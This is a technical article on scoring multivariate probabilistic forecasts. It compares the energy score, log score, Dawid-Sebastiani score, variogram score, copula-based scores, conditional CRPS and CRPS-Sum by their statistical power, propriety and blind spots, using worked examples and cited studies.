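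Smaller errors are much harder to detect. Halving a small error divides μ by about four. If the scores are exact, σ also halves, so we need four times as many occasions. If sampling noise dominates, σ hardly changes, and we need 16 times as many.

### Nineteen errors of matched difficulty

Marcotte and colleagues used this method to compare scores on 19 types of error. Eleven affect the marginal distributions, six affect the correlations, and two affect the number of modes (separate peaks) of the joint distribution. The paths had between 16 and 4,096 values. For each type of error and path length, they adjusted the error's size until the log score detected it with a power of 0.8 at n = 30. They then measured how well other scores detected the same error, estimating μ and σ from 1,000 simulated trials.

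The table shows some of the results for n = 30. Each number is the highest power at any ensemble size, averaged over the path lengths. The CRPS and the energy score were each computed in two ways, and the table shows the result from the better one.

| Error in the forecast | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score | Dawid-Sebastiani score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong mean for one value | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
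| Wrong mean for all values | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Missing skewness | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Missing equal correlations between all values | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Equal correlations that do not exist | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| Missing correlations within separate pairs | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 |
| One mode instead of two | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Two modes instead of one | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

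Because the CRPS ignores correlations, its power in those rows should equal the test's false positive rate of 0.05. It is 0.08 or 0.09 instead because taking the highest power over many ensemble sizes favours lucky results. Other values close to 0.09 therefore mean that a score detected almost nothing. Most scores had values this low when the forecast had the wrong skewness or number of modes.

The energy score was good at detecting wrong means but poor at detecting wrong correlations. By the formula, a test with a power of 0.25 at 30 occasions needs about 200 occasions to reach a power of 0.8, while a test with a power of 0.51 at 30 occasions needs about 67. The Dawid-Sebastiani score had an advantage here because the simulated values were normally distributed. It requires more paths than values per path, because it inverts the ensemble's covariance matrix.

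Matching the difficulty in this way makes the individual correlations very small on long paths. The missing correlation is 0.21 for 16 values but only 0.0012 for 4,096 values. It is still reasonable to expect a score to find such an error, because small correlations between all pairs add up. For 16 values, the variance of a path's total is about four times what the forecast implies, and for 4,096 values it is almost six times.

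The energy score detects these errors poorly because they are concentrated in one direction, the one in which all values rise and fall together. The forecast has far too little variance in that direction and nearly the right variance in every other. Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, so on a long path the variation in the other directions hides most of the error.

### Why wrong means require more paths than values

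Wrong means are easy to detect only if the ensemble is large. In the simulations, the CRPS and the energy score reached a power of 0.8 for paths of up to 32 values with at least 1,024 sampled paths. When there were fewer sampled paths than values in a path, the power of both scores fell below 0.2, and they would have needed about 300 occasions to match the log score.

A short calculation explains this for the energy score. Suppose the d values are independent with variance 1, and the errors in their means form a vector of length a. If d is large, exact scores give

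μ ≈ a²/(2√(2d)) and σ ≈ a/√(2d).

The ratio μ/σ is a/2, the same as for the log score, so with unlimited paths the energy score would detect this error as well as the log score does. With exact scores, the variance of the score difference is only a²/(2d), but sampling noise from the two ensembles adds about 1/m. The log score detects the error with a power of 0.8 at n = 30 when a is 0.91. For an error of that size, sampling noise makes up most of the variance whenever m is below about 2.4d.

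For 30 occasions, the energy score's power is then about 0.12 with a tenth as many paths as values, 0.38 with equally many, and 0.72 with ten times as many. Adding occasions always helps, but adding paths can't raise the power above the limit for exact scores. That limit is low for detecting missing correlations.

### A solar forecast that does not fit the pattern

Marcotte and colleagues also tested the scores on more realistic data. They trained TACTiS, a copula-based forecasting model, on the output of solar plants and treated its forecast as the true distribution. Each path covered 12 hours in ten-minute steps and contained 9,864 values. The earlier results suggest that the energy score should detect very little with m = 100 and n = 30.

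They then introduced three errors and calculated how much profit each would cost an operator who chooses which plants to run and pays a penalty for failing to deliver electricity it has sold.

| Error | Loss of profit | CRPS | Energy score | Variogram score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlations | 2.3% | 0.05 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| All values multiplied by 1.05 | 3.0% | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.05 added to all values | 5.1% | 1.0 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

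The energy score always detected the missing correlations but usually missed the added constant, which cost more than twice as much as the missing correlations. The paper's appendix reports lower power in some cases, including 0.30 for the multiplied values and 0.10 for the added constant under the energy score, but the pattern is the same.

The result on correlations was perfect partly because the error was much larger than in the simulations. Solar plants share the same sunrise and often the same clouds, so a forecast that treats them as independent is badly wrong. The log score's power was practically 1, compared with 0.8 in the simulations. In a separate simulation with 16 values, the power of every score except the CRPS approached 1 as the missing correlation grew.

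Marcotte and colleagues point out that their experiment also biases the estimated power upwards, because it leaves out some of the sampling noise. Drawing new paths from the model took a lot of computation, so they reused the same 100. Each path served once as the outcome while the other 99 served as the forecast, with or without the error.

They suggest that the energy score missed the added constant because the paths have so many values. The way distances combine errors may also matter. If a plant's output is certain to be zero at some hour, adding 0.05 to the forecast for that hour raises its CRPS by 0.05. In the energy score, the same change adds only 0.0025 to a squared distance that may already be large from variable output elsewhere in the path.

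The result for correlations did not hold for two other data sets. With correlations removed, the energy score's power was 0.34 for air pollution and 0.35 for electricity use, although the log score again almost always detected the error. The solar result is therefore weak evidence that 100 paths and 30 occasions are enough for paths with thousands of values.

### Simulated financial markets

Paths in real evaluations can also be short, and the competing forecasts can be wrong in several ways at once. Alexander and Coulon created such conditions in financial simulations, where eight models each forecast the next day's values of eight series. They treated one model as the truth and scored all eight against 5,000 outcomes drawn from it. They repeated this every quarter over many years, with each model in turn as the truth.

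When the true model had changing volatility and correlations, the variogram score of order 0.5 rated a wrong model above the true one on 31% to 32% of single occasions, depending on the data. The figure was 39% to 42% for the energy score and 50% to 54% for the variogram score of order 2. When scores were averaged over 100 outcomes, the energy score still sometimes rated some wrong models above the true one. The variogram score of order 0.5 was more reliable, but it too sometimes gave a better score to the wrong model most similar to the true one.

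We can roughly convert these error rates into sample sizes. If score differences were normally distributed, an error rate of 40% would mean that μ/σ is 0.25, and reaching a power of 0.8 would take about 96 occasions. At an error rate of 32%, it would take about 28. These numbers are only a guide, because the real differences are not normal and the rates are averages over seven wrong models, but they suggest that the choice of score can matter as much as tripling the length of the test period.

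### What benchmarks use

Marcotte and colleagues reviewed the data sets commonly used to test multivariate forecasting models. Electricity forecasts had 8,880 values per path and were evaluated on 7 occasions, while forecasts of Wikipedia page views had 60,000 values per path and were evaluated on 5. The studies used between 100 and 1,000 sampled paths. The small number of occasions was partly a choice, since the electricity data contained 5,790 time points.

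Newer benchmarks cover more kinds of data, but many still have few forecast occasions per task. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) uses up to 20 forecast dates for data sets with fewer than 10 series, up to 10 for those with 10 to 2,000, and only one for larger ones. *FETS Benchmark* (2026), which covers energy data, has 35 forecast windows for each model and horizon but scores only point forecasts.

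Choi and colleagues' experiments on fev-bench tasks used at most 100 paths and between 3 and 32 combinations of series and forecast date per task. One hourly data set on electricity transformers had 16 such combinations, with 1,176 values in each path. Most tasks have too few combinations to support firm conclusions on their own, but averaging over all the tasks helps if a method is better on most of them.

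Some recent work uses more data. *Stochastic weather generators for high-frequency wind vector time series* (2026) compares energy scores on 185 test days, with 474 members per forecast. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026) and *Probabilistic Circuits for Irregular Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (2026) both draw 1,000 samples per forecast. Drawing more samples is usually easier than adding forecast occasions, because it takes only computing time, while more occasions require more historical data or a longer wait.

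But more paths don't always settle a comparison. Yao and colleagues compared their model PathFM with TimesFM-3, adding a simple model of dependence over time to the latter. They measured each model's average improvement over a simple seasonal forecast across 94 tasks, combining six path scores, including the energy score. With 32 independent paths per forecast, PathFM's improvement was 0.31 percentage points smaller than TimesFM-3's (95% interval from 1.76 points smaller to 1.07 points larger). With 2,000 paths, it was 0.57 points larger (interval from 0.53 points smaller to 1.74 points larger).

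Using over 60 times as many paths narrowed the interval by only about a fifth, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between tasks. If the lead really is 0.57 points and new tasks vary as much as the old ones, detecting it with a power of 0.8 would take about 760 tasks.

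## Which other scores measure dependence, and what does each miss?

The energy score penalizes every kind of error, but its penalty for wrong dependence is often small. Several other scores give dependence more weight, but each either needs more than a set of sampled paths or does not penalize some errors at all.

The two forecasts from the earlier example are a convenient test. Forecast A gives equal weight to the paths (0, 0) and (2, 2), forecast B gives equal weight to (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the outcome is (2, 2). The forecasts have identical marginals, but the energy score is 0.707 for A and 1.293 for B.

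### The log score needs a density

If the forecast has a joint density f, the log score is

LogS(F, y) = −log f(y).

The log score is strictly proper. For a forecast with discrete outcomes, such as A, it uses the probability of the observed outcome instead of the density. A gives that outcome a probability of ½, so its score is −log ½ ≈ 0.693. B gives it a probability of zero, so its score is infinite.

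The log score depends only on the density the forecast gives to the outcome. If A's other path were (200, 200) instead of (0, 0), its score for this outcome would still be 0.693. The mistake would show over many occasions, because (0, 0) would sometimes occur, but on a single occasion the log score is the same whether the remaining probability is near the outcome or far from it.

For an ensemble, the user first has to estimate the density. A common method places a small normal distribution around each path and averages these distributions. With a standard deviation of 1, A scores 2.51 and B scores 3.84. With a standard deviation of 0.5, they score 1.14 and 8.45, so the gap grows from 1.3 to 7.3 although the paths are the same. Ziel and Berk warn that such approximations get worse as paths get longer.

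When a density is available, the log score has a useful property that the energy score lacks. By Sklar's theorem, the joint density is the product of the marginal densities fᵢ and the copula density c, so

LogS(F, y) = −log c(F₁(y₁), …, F_d(y_d)) − Σᵢ log fᵢ(yᵢ).

The first term belongs to the copula and the second to the marginals. Fissler and Hoga (2024), in *How to Compare Copula Forecasts?*, computed both terms for models of the daily returns of five stock market indices, using 223 days in 2022. Two of the models use Student's t distribution but update their volatilities and correlations in different ways:

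| Model | Marginal term | Copula term | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| t-DCC | −13.80 | −1.33 | −15.13 |
| t-GAS | −13.85 | −1.11 | −14.96 |

The t-DCC model has the better log score because its copula term is lower by 0.22, although its marginal term is slightly worse. The log scores alone do not show this.

### The Dawid-Sebastiani score uses only means and covariances

The Dawid-Sebastiani score replaces the density with the forecast's mean path μ and covariance matrix Σ:

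DSS(F, y) = log det Σ + (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

The first term penalises wide forecasts. The second is a squared distance from the mean path, and it gives a deviation more weight if the forecast has little variance in that direction. For normal forecasts, the score is equivalent to the log score, so it is strictly proper among normal distributions. Among all distributions with finite variances, it is proper but not strictly proper.

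The Dawid–Sebastiani score is very sensitive to missing correlations. If two values each have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, treating them as independent raises the expected score by −log(1 − ρ²). This increase is 1.02 for a correlation of 0.8 and grows without limit as the correlation approaches 1.

But some dependence involves no correlation. Suppose Monday's demand differs from its usual level by a normal amount with mean 0 and variance 1, and Tuesday's differs by the same amount, in the same or the opposite direction with equal probability. The correlation is 0, so a forecast of two independent normal values has the same mean and covariance matrix as the truth and gets the same score for every outcome. Yet the true two-day total is exactly at its usual level half the time, which almost never happens under the independent forecast.

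The score can't be computed for A or B because it needs more paths than values per path, and each has two paths of two values. Adding a small amount to the variances makes it computable, but the result depends on the amount. Adding 0.1 gives scores of −0.6 for A and 18.4 for B, and adding 0.5 gives 1.0 and 4.2.

An ensemble that barely meets the minimum size still gives an unreliable score. For 28-day paths, the score can be computed with 29 members, but with fewer than 31 independent members the expected value of the second term is infinite, even for a correct normal forecast. The correct value of that term is 28, but it averages 40 with 100 members and 28.9 with 1,000.

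### The variogram score compares differences within the path

Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Variogram-Based Proper Scoring Rules for Probabilistic Forecasts of Multivariate Quantities*, wanted a score that works with ensembles and is more sensitive to correlations than the energy score. They borrowed the variogram, which geostatisticians use to describe how much values at two places differ on average. Their score compares observed and forecast differences for every pair of coordinates:

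VS(F, y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (|yᵢ − yⱼ|^p − E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p)².

The user chooses the order p > 0 and the weights wᵢⱼ ≥ 0. Computing the score requires only sampled paths, which give the average difference for each pair.

For the outcome (2, 2), the difference between the days is 0. Both of A's paths also have a difference of 0, so A scores 0. Both of B's paths have a difference of 2. With weights of 1, and counting each pair in both directions as the formula does, B scores 2 × 4^p, which is 4 for p = 0.5, 8 for p = 1 and 32 for p = 2.

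The single path (1, 1) also scores 0, and so does the single path (100, 100). Adding a constant c to every coordinate changes nothing, because

(Xᵢ + c) − (Xⱼ + c) = Xᵢ − Xⱼ.

As Stock points out, random errors that are the same for every coordinate cancel too. Suppose daily demand has variance 1 and every pair of days has correlation 0.5. If a forecaster adds the same random amount, with mean 0 and variance 4, to every value in a path, the variances rise to 5 and the correlations to 0.9. The standard deviation of the 28-day total rises from 20 to 60, but the variogram score doesn't change, whatever the outcome.

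The absolute values also hide the direction of a change. If demand rises from 10 to 11 to 12, a forecast that it will fall from 12 to 11 to 10 still gets a perfect score of 0.

The score is nevertheless proper. For each pair, it is the squared error of the forecast mean of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p, and the true mean minimises the expected squared error. This argument requires |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p to have a finite variance. The score is not strictly proper, because many distributions share the same means for every pair.

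With p = 2, and if the two coordinates have equal means, the forecast difference is

E|Xᵢ − Xⱼ|² = σᵢ² + σⱼ² − 2ρᵢⱼσᵢσⱼ.

With p = 2, the variogram score depends directly on both the correlation and the variances, so errors in the two can offset each other. Like the Dawid-Sebastiani score, it also cannot detect the dependence with random signs, because the mean squared difference is 2 both in that case and under independence. With p = 1, the score can tell the two cases apart, because the mean absolute difference is 0.80 with random signs and 1.13 under independence.

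The order p also determines how heavily large differences count. Suppose a forecast gives a difference of exactly 1 for each of two pairs of values, and the observed differences are 2 and 10. With p = 2, the second pair contributes 1,089 times as much to the score as the first. With p = 0.5, it contributes about 27 times as much. The R package scoringutils uses p = 0.5 and equal weights by default in its *variogram_score_multivariate* function.

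Equal weights are questionable for long paths. A 28-day path has 378 pairs of days, of which only 27 (7%) are neighbours. Distant days are often only weakly related, so their pairs may add mostly noise. Weighting the pair of days i and j by 1/|i − j| raises the neighbours' share of the total weight from 7% to 33%. Pic and colleagues note that such weights can make errors easier to detect. A weight of zero removes a pair from the score.

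Small ensembles bias this score too. Estimating the mean difference from M independent paths raises the expected squared error of each pair by the variance of |Xᵢ − Xⱼ|^p divided by M. This favours forecasts whose differences vary too little. Subtracting an estimate of this increase removes the bias.

### Errors that no pair of days reveals

The Dawid-Sebastiani and variogram scores use only information about pairs of coordinates, so both miss dependence that appears only among three or more. Suppose demand on each of three days is either 9 or 11, and the number of busy days, those with demand of 11, is always odd. If the four possible paths (one with three busy days and three with a single busy day) are equally likely, then any two days are independent of each other, even though together they determine the third.

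A forecast that treats the three days as independent gets the same Dawid-Sebastiani and variogram scores as the true distribution, whatever p and the weights are. But it assigns a probability of one eighth to a total of 33, when the true probability is one quarter. The error does raise the expected energy score, from 1.061 to 1.122, and the expected log score, from 1.386 to 2.079.

### Scoring the copula separately

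Since the copula contains all the dependence, it is tempting to score it directly. If we knew the true marginal distributions G₁, …, G_d, we could convert each observed value into its probability level,

uᵢ = Gᵢ(yᵢ).

The resulting list u would be a draw from the true copula. Ziel and Berk apply a multivariate score to the forecast copula C and this copula observation u, usually the energy score, and multiply the result by a weighted sum of CRPS values for the marginals:

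MCS(F, y) = CS(C, u) × Σᵢ aᵢ CRPS(Fᵢ, yᵢ).

They call this a marginal-copula score. They multiply the CRPS and the copula score rather than adding them because only the CRPS has units, which are those of the data. They state that the product is strictly proper if both scores are strictly proper and the marginals are continuous.

This doesn't follow. Write MS for the marginal part. The expected product is

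E[MS × CS] = E[MS] × E[CS] + Cov(MS, CS).

The true distribution minimises both the mean marginal score and the mean copula score, but another forecast can have a lower covariance between the two scores. Suppose there are two equally likely outcomes, with copula scores of 1 and 3. A forecast with marginal scores of 1 and 3 has a mean marginal score of 2 and a mean product of 5. A forecast with marginal scores of 3 and 2 has a worse mean marginal score, 2.5, but a better mean product, 4.5.

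The failure also occurs with the actual scores. Take two independent values, each uniform between 0 and 1, and a forecaster who reports the correct copula. The copula's energy score is 0.12 if the outcome is at the centre of the unit square and 0.50 if it is at a corner. Multiplying by it gives more weight to marginal errors when the outcome is extreme. As a result, the marginal forecast with the lowest expected product has a density of about 1.5 at the ends of the interval and 0.74 in the middle, instead of 1 everywhere. (Ziel and Berk also subtract a constant from the copula score, which makes the imbalance larger.)

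When Ziel and Berk estimate the score from data, they subtract the covariance between the marginal and copula scores, which amounts to multiplying the two scores' averages. If the copula observations were known and both averages were positive, the true distribution would minimise this product in expectation. But the product summarises a whole test period, so it is not a scoring rule for a single forecast.

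A second problem is that nobody knows the true marginals. Using the forecast's own marginals instead rewards forecasts that are too wide. If a forecast is extremely wide, nearly every outcome falls near its middle, so the copula observation is almost always close to (½, ½). In the uniform example, such a forecast would get a copula score of about 0.12, while the true distribution averages 0.26. Even a slight widening improves the combined score, because it raises the expected CRPS in proportion to the square of the widening but lowers the expected copula score in proportion to the widening itself.

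Ziel and Berk acknowledge that a wrong forecast can beat the true one in this way. To address this, they rank the estimated probability levels for each coordinate over the whole test period and spread them evenly between 0 and 1. This corrects a forecast that is always too wide by the same factor, but not one whose errors change over time. For example, if a forecast is too low on every summer day and too high on every winter day, the ranks are high on all days of a summer path and low on all days of a winter path, which looks like strong dependence.

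### Why no score can judge the copula alone

Fissler and Hoga prove that, unless the marginals are fixed and correct, no score has an expected value that is lowest only for the true copula.

Suppose a shop's demand on Monday and Tuesday is independent and uniform between 9 and 11 in ordinary weeks, and independent and uniform between 19 and 21 in promotion weeks. The true copula is independence in both kinds of week, so a valid copula score would have to give independence the lowest expected value in both. When the shop doesn't know which kind of week is coming, the expected score is an average of those two, so independence would still have the lowest. But demand on the two days then has a correlation of 0.99, so the score would favor the wrong copula.

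If all the competing forecasts have the same, correct marginals, any strictly proper score for the whole path will identify the true copula. If the shared marginals are wrong, it may not. Suppose two independent values each have a standard deviation of 1, and every forecast gives them normal marginals with a standard deviation of 2. The forecast with the best expected log score then has a correlation of 0.71 or −0.71, although the true correlation is 0. The false correlation narrows the joint distribution, which partly makes up for the marginals being too wide.

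This limits what we can conclude from experiments such as those of Choi and colleagues, who gave every method the same values to reshuffle. Their energy scores show which joint forecast is better with those marginals, but not necessarily which copula is closer to the truth.

Fissler and Hoga propose a two-step comparison. The first step tests whether the marginal scores differ, and the second compares the copula scores only if the first finds no significant difference. They choose the thresholds so that the whole procedure has a false positive rate of 5%. The procedure shows whether a rejection came from the marginals or the copula, but errors in the marginals still make differences between copulas harder to detect. In simulations with five variables and 150 occasions, the second step detected the difference between two copulas in 59% of cases when both forecasts had small errors in their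 marginals, and in 24% when both had large ones. The first step can also miss a real difference in the marginals when the sample is small.

### The conditional CRPS depends on the order

Roordink and Hess (2024), in *Scoring rule nets*, avoid copulas by splitting the joint distribution into a chain of forecasts for single values. For two days, the conditional CRPS is

CCRPS(F, y) = CRPS(F(Y₁), y₁) + CRPS(F(Y₂ | Y₁ = y₁), y₂).

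The first term scores the marginal forecast for Monday. The second scores the forecast for Tuesday conditional on Monday's observed value. In longer paths, each further value adds a term conditioned on all the earlier values.

In the test example, both forecasts have a CRPS of 0.5 for Monday. Given that Monday was 2, A assigns probability 1 to Tuesday being 2, while B assigns probability 1 to it being 0. The totals for the two days are 0.5 for A and 2.5 for B.

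The full chain is strictly proper for distributions with finite means that are either discrete or have a density. It determines the whole joint distribution, so it also detects the three-day pattern that pairs of days cannot reveal.

The conditioning makes this score hard to apply to ensembles. In an ensemble drawn from a continuous distribution, almost certainly no path has exactly the value observed on Monday, so the paths don't directly give a forecast for Tuesday conditional on that value. The score is convenient for forecasts with a known formula, such as normal distributions and mixtures of them, and for models that generate one step at a time. For models that generate one step at a time, if the conditioning follows time order, the score is the sum of the CRPS values of the one-step-ahead forecasts, each made with the actual values of the preceding days.

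The chain can start with any coordinate, and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose the demand for two products is normal, with standard deviations of 1 and 5 and a correlation of 0.8. One forecast ignores the correlation but is otherwise correct. The other has the correct correlation and variances but sets the means too high, by 1 for the first product and by 4 for the second. Their expected scores exceed that of the true distribution by these amounts:

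| Forecast | Product with standard deviation 1 first | Product with standard deviation 5 first |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the correlation | 1.128 | 0.226 |
| Means too high | 0.271 | 0.939 |

If the less variable product comes first, the penalty for ignoring the correlation applies to the more variable one and is five times as large. Standardising the products would remove the reversal in this example, but the second forecast's penalty would still depend on the order of the products.

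For their neural networks, Roordink and Hess use a version that doesn't put the values in a single order. It sums the CRPS for each value alone and for each value conditioned on each other value, which avoids inverting large matrices. But with three or more coordinates, this version again uses only pairs, so it misses the three-day pattern.

Roordink and Hess also find that a two-value version of the score rises more steeply than the energy score or the log score when the forecast correlation is wrong. They present this as a solution to the energy score's weakness, but a steeper rise alone doesn't make an error easier to detect.

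### Choosing scores that complement each other

The table uses p = 0.5 for the variogram score and starts the conditional CRPS with Monday.

| Score | What it needs | Strictly proper? | A | B | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | sampled paths | yes | 0.707 | 1.293 | no error in expectation, but penalties for wrong dependence are often small |
| Log score | joint density | yes | 0.693 | infinite | on one occasion, where the rest of the probability lies |
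| Dawid-Sebastiani | means and an invertible covariance matrix | only among normal distributions | undefined | undefined | dependence without correlation |
| Variogram score | sampled paths | no | 0 | 4 | the same shift in every coordinate |
| Marginal-copula score | forecast copula and the true marginals | no | not applicable | not applicable | marginals with too much weight on extremes |
| Conditional CRPS, full chain | conditional distributions | yes, if discrete or with a density | 0.5 | 2.5 | no error in expectation, but the order affects the penalties |
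| Conditional CRPS, pairs only | pairwise conditional distributions | not for three or more values | 1 | 5 | patterns that involve three or more values |

For an ensemble, a sensible set of scores is the CRPS for each step, the variogram score and the energy score. The variogram score is sensitive to many of the dependence errors that the CRPS cannot detect, and the CRPS detects the shifts that the variogram score misses. The energy score can detect patterns that both of these miss, although it may need a lot of data. Pic and colleagues quote Scheuerer and Hamill's own advice that "several different scores be always considered before drawing conclusions".

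Adding the three scores together would give a strictly proper score if the energy score has a positive weight, but reporting them separately is more informative. If a new model improves the energy score and the CRPS but worsens the variogram score, the gain probably comes from better marginals, and the model's dependence is worth checking.

Reporting more scores also creates more chances to find a favourable one. Five independent tests at the 5% level have a 23% chance of finding at least one significant difference between two equally good forecasts. Scores computed from the same forecasts are not independent, so the figure will differ in practice, but it is best to choose the main score before seeing the results.

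## Can a path be scored by its total, its peak or its timing?

A shop that buys stock once a month cares mainly about the month's total demand, and we can score a path forecast on that total. We sum each sampled path and the observed path, then compute the CRPS of the forecast totals against the observed total. The same method works for the highest value, the day stock runs out, or any other quantity we can calculate from a path. The score measures the error that matters for the decision but ignores everything else about the path.

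### Two rules for building proper scores

Pic and colleagues build such scores from two principles. The first is transformation. Let T be a rule that turns a path into a number or another list of numbers, and write T(F) for the distribution of T(X) when X is a draw from F. If S is a proper score, then so is

S_T(F, y) = S(T(F), T(y)).

The proof is that if outcomes follow G, their transformed values follow T(G), so no forecast of those values can have a lower expected score than T(G). A forecaster who issues G is scored on T(G) and therefore gets the lowest possible expected score.

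The second principle is aggregation. If every Sᵢ is proper and no weight wᵢ is negative, then Σᵢ wᵢSᵢ is proper, because the true distribution minimises the expected value of every term. The variogram score uses both principles, since it transforms pairs of values and adds up their squared errors.

A strictly proper score S may no longer be strictly proper when it is applied to a transformation T of the path. For example, if T is the total, every forecast with the right distribution of the total gets the best expected score, however wrong it is about individual days. If T never turns two different paths into the same result, the new score is still strictly proper. A weighted sum of proper scores with nonnegative weights is strictly proper if at least one score with a positive weight is strictly proper.

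Parts that are not strictly proper can also be strictly proper together, and the energy score is an example. For two days and β = 1, it equals π/2 times the average CRPS of the weighted totals

cos θ × Monday + sin θ × Tuesday

over all angles θ. This follows because the average of |cos θ x₁ + sin θ x₂| over all angles is 2/π times the length of (x₁, x₂). Longer paths have the same property with a different constant. The plain total corresponds to only one direction among all of these, so a large error in the total may change the energy score only a little.

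### The two test forecasts again

Forecast A has the paths (0, 0) and (2, 2), forecast B has (0, 2) and (2, 0), and the outcome is again (2, 2), which has a total of 4. A's totals are 0 and 4, so their average error is 2 and half the average distance between draws is 1. The CRPS of A's total is therefore 2 − 1 = 1. B's total is always 2, so its average error is 2, the distance between draws is 0, and its CRPS is 2. The daily CRPS values were the same for both forecasts.

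The table adds three other transformations. The last two columns give the expected scores if A is the true distribution.

| What we score | A, outcome (2, 2) | B, outcome (2, 2) | A, expected | B, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| First day above 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| First value and daily change | 0.5 | 1.296 | 0.5 | 1.296 |
| Whole path (energy score) | 0.707 | 1.293 | 0.707 | 1.293 |

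B gets a perfect score for the maximum on this occasion because both of its paths peak at 2. The score reveals B's mistake only when (0, 0) occurs, so scoring a single feature still requires many occasions.

### When a threshold is first crossed

Yao and colleagues score timing with the CRPS of the first step at which a path crosses a threshold. Their threshold is the highest value in the most recent stretch of history, up to the length of the forecast horizon. If a path of L steps never crosses it, they record the time as L + 1. The table above uses the same convention, so A's path (0, 0) counts as crossing on day 3.

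Perez-Diaz and colleagues point out that crossing times depend strongly on how long high values persist. Suppose demand has a 5% chance of exceeding a threshold on each of 28 days. The chance of at least one crossing is 76% if the days are independent, but only 5% if demand is the same every day.

The value recorded for "no crossing" affects how much a forecaster loses by missing a crossing. With a 28-day horizon, a forecaster who is certain that no crossing will occur loses only 1 point if it happens on day 28, but 28 points if it happens on day 1. A user who considers any missed crossing serious could record "no crossing" as a larger number, or add a separate score for whether a crossing occurs. Either change keeps the score proper if the user makes it in advance.

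### Scoring the changes from day to day

The energy score gives no special weight to neighbouring days. Yao and colleagues' differenced energy score does so by first converting each path into its starting value and its successive changes,

D(x) = (x₁, x₂ − x₁, …, x_L − x_{L−1}),

and then computing the energy score of the result. We can recover the whole path from this list, so the differenced score is still strictly proper. Without the first value, adding the same amount to every day would leave the score unchanged.

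When demand is the same on all 28 days, with variance 1, a forecast that treats the days as independent raises the expected energy score by 14.3% over the true distribution's score. It raises the expected differenced score from 0.56 to about 2.2, almost a fourfold increase. The contrast is partly due to the example, in which the true daily changes are exactly zero and leave little irreducible uncertainty.

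But differencing also makes the score less sensitive to a constant error in the mean. Suppose the days are independent, and the forecast is correct except that its mean is 0.5 too high on every day. The energy score rises by 12%, but the differenced score rises by only 0.2%, because the shift affects only the first of the 28 numbers. Strict propriety guarantees a penalty for both errors, and the transformation determines how large each penalty is.

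### Pooling nearby places or days

A forecast that predicts a spike on the wrong day can score worse than one that predicts no spike. Suppose demand is 0 every day except Thursday, when it spikes to 10, and a forecaster predicts with certainty that the spike will come on Wednesday. The summed CRPS is 20, because the forecast is off by 10 on both days. A forecaster who predicts no spike scores 10. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It also affects the energy score, which is 14.1 for the mistimed spike and 10 for no spike.

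Pooling avoids the penalty for mistiming by scoring the average, total or maximum over a group of neighbouring days or places, which Pic and colleagues call a patch. If the patch is Wednesday and Thursday, the CRPS of the total is 0 for the forecast with the mistimed spike and 10 for the forecast with no spike. But a forecast of 1,000 on Wednesday and −990 on Thursday also scores 0, so pooled scores should be used with a score that is sensitive to errors inside the patch.

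The patched energy score computes an energy score within each patch and adds up the results. Pic and colleagues simulated fields on a 20 by 20 grid, with 500 observations and 100-member ensembles. The ordinary energy score did not significantly detect forecasts that were too rough or too smooth. The patched version did at every patch size they tried, because it leaves out distant pairs of points that add mostly noise. But it cannot detect errors in dependence between points that never share a patch.

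This trade-off also appeared in real forecasts of wind speed over central Europe, made five days ahead on 1,045 occasions. Pic and colleagues compared two corrected forecasts with identical marginals. The dependence in the first came from the original weather ensemble, and in the second from past weather. The first had the better energy score, but the second had the better patched energy score, computed on patches of three by three grid points. They concluded that the first forecast probably describes long-range dependence better and the second short-range dependence.

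The score we apply after the transformation matters too. Pic and colleagues also scored the fraction of points in each patch where the wind exceeded a threshold, using the squared error of the forecast's mean fraction. The two forecasts got exactly the same score, because the mean of a fraction, like the mean of a total, depends only on the marginals. For the same reason, A and B both have a squared error of 4 for the total, although their CRPS values differ.

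Rasp and colleagues use a pooled CRPS to evaluate rainfall forecasts from WeatherNext 3. They compute the CRPS of the average or maximum rainfall in a patch around each grid point. They find no systematic loss of skill relative to ECMWF's physics-based ensemble as the patches grow. This is useful evidence for flood forecasting, which depends on rain over a whole area, but it doesn't show that each sampled map looks realistic.

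### CRPS-Sum and errors that cancel

Researchers often compare forecasts of several variables by CRPS-Sum, which adds up the variables at each time step, computes the CRPS of that sum, and averages the results over time. It was proposed as a multivariate score alongside GP-Copula, a forecasting model that joins marginals with a normal copula. CRPS-Sum is proper but not strictly proper. It doesn't measure dependence over time because it scores each time step separately.

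Errors in different variables can cancel in the sum. If a forecast is 5 units too high for one product and 5 too low for another, its total is right. Koochali, Schichtel and colleagues exploited this in *Random Noise vs State-of-the-Art Probabilistic Forecasting Methods* (2022), using daily exchange rates for eight countries. Their first naive model forecast every country's rate as the average of the eight latest rates, plus a little noise. Their second used each country's own latest rate, again with a little noise.

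| Forecast | CRPS-Sum | CRPS | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-Copula | 0.0070 | 0.0092 | 0.0043 |
| Same average for every country | 0.0049 | 0.4425 | 0.2037 |
| Each country's latest rate | 0.0048 | 0.0077 | 0.0032 |

The first naive model is useless for any single country, and its CRPS is 48 times GP-Copula's. But eight copies of the average rate have the same sum as the original eight rates, so its CRPS-Sum is almost identical to the second model's and better than GP-Copula's.

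The second naive model is weaker evidence against CRPS-Sum because it beats GP-Copula on all three scores, including the strictly proper energy score. A more likely explanation is that the latest exchange rate is hard to improve on over short horizons.

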